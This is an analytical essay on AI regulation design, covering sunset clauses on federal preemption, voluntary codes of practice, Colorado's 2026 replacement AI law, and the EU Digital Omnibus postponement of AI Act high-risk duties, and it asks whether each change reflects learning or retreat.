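The most important choice in a sunset clause is which part of the law expires. In the *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (January 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity and its allies asked Congress to preempt some state laws temporarily while it wrote a national framework. An expiration date on preemption gives companies that want a single national rule a reason to help Congress finish one, whereas an expiration date on safety duties lets opponents of those duties end them just by delaying renewal. A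 sunset can also end a law that has broad support. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed on September 30, 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress took six weeks to revive it.

Codes of practice can contain more technical detail than a statute, and their authors can update them without a vote in parliament. Independent experts drafted the EU's code for general-purpose models in less than a year. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argues that the EU's mechanisms for updating its rules partly adapt them to new generations of models. But companies can decline to sign a voluntary code, as Meta did with the EU's, and those that help write one have an interest in keeping it lenient.

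These methods work best together. A statute can set lasting duties, such as reporting incidents, and leave test methods to a code or an agency. Expiry dates are best kept for provisions like preemption, which can lapse without reducing public protection.

### Colorado's replacement law

When legislators revise a law, they are often partly learning and partly retreating. They are learning if they have found a specific fault and the new rule serves the original aim better, and retreating if they give up part of that aim because the law's opponents were powerful.

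Colorado's 2024 act required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and attempts to amend it failed twice in 2025. After xAI sued, a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026 while the case was pending (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14.

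Businesses gained most from Colorado's latest changes to its AI law. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the requirements that were removed, including the duty of care, risk-management programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Health-care companies, insurers and creditors also received special accommodations, according to Holland & Knight (2026). People affected by an automated decision kept a right to be told about it and, in some cases, to correct wrong information and have a person reconsider the decision. They also gained from a new rule that a company can't use a contract to make someone else pay for its own discriminatory use of AI.

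Supporters can describe Colorado's rewrite of its AI law as learning from experience. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) describes the new law as narrower and more operational because it focuses on tools that materially influence important decisions. Legislators had been working on a revision since 2024, long before xAI sued, and the replacement had broad bipartisan support, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reported.

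The case for calling it a retreat is stronger. No company ever had to comply with the old act, so legislators had only predictions about how it would work. They could have narrowed its scope and kept the impact assessments, which would have shown whether the tools discriminated. Instead, they removed both the assessments and the reports to the attorney general, which made it harder for a later legislature to find out whether the new law is enough.

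### The EU's postponement

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 27, 2026, was the first substantive amendment to the AI Act. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices now begin on August 2, 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for frontier models.

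*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) explains that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards and that some countries were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. European leaders had also pressed the Commission to simplify regulation to make companies more competitive.

Providers of high-risk systems got another sixteen months or a year to comply, depending on the product. Companies that had prepared on time benefited least, and may prepare more slowly for the next deadline. Job applicants and borrowers have to wait longer for protection. The Commission accepted this delay, arguing that companies might otherwise find the rules impossible or extremely expensive to follow. The Commission's AI Office also gained wider enforcement powers, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission had estimated that its proposal would require 53 more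 staff to supervise additional systems and run a testing program.

The argument that the EU's postponement was learning is stronger than the same argument about Colorado, because the missing standards were a specific fault that anyone could verify. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), from Danish Standards, explains that the postponement gives companies time to receive the standards before they have to comply. The EU also added bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives December 2, 2026 as the date for both bans.

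Critics think the EU keeps giving way on its AI rules. A study described in the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* (2026) found that the rules are hard to change but not hard to remove, and called the recent changes a partial retreat. The Omnibus gives this view some support, since the EU took only eight months to postpone duties that had taken more than three years to agree. Consumer groups had also warned that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

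Whether the postponement is a retreat depends largely on what happens before December 2027. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once the standards were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. The adopted law sets fixed dates instead. This makes planning easier, but if the standards are late again, companies will ask for another delay. The EU could have postponed the expensive duties and still required companies to register their high-risk systems and report serious incidents from August 2026. It would then have had evidence of actual harm when deciding whether to grant another delay.
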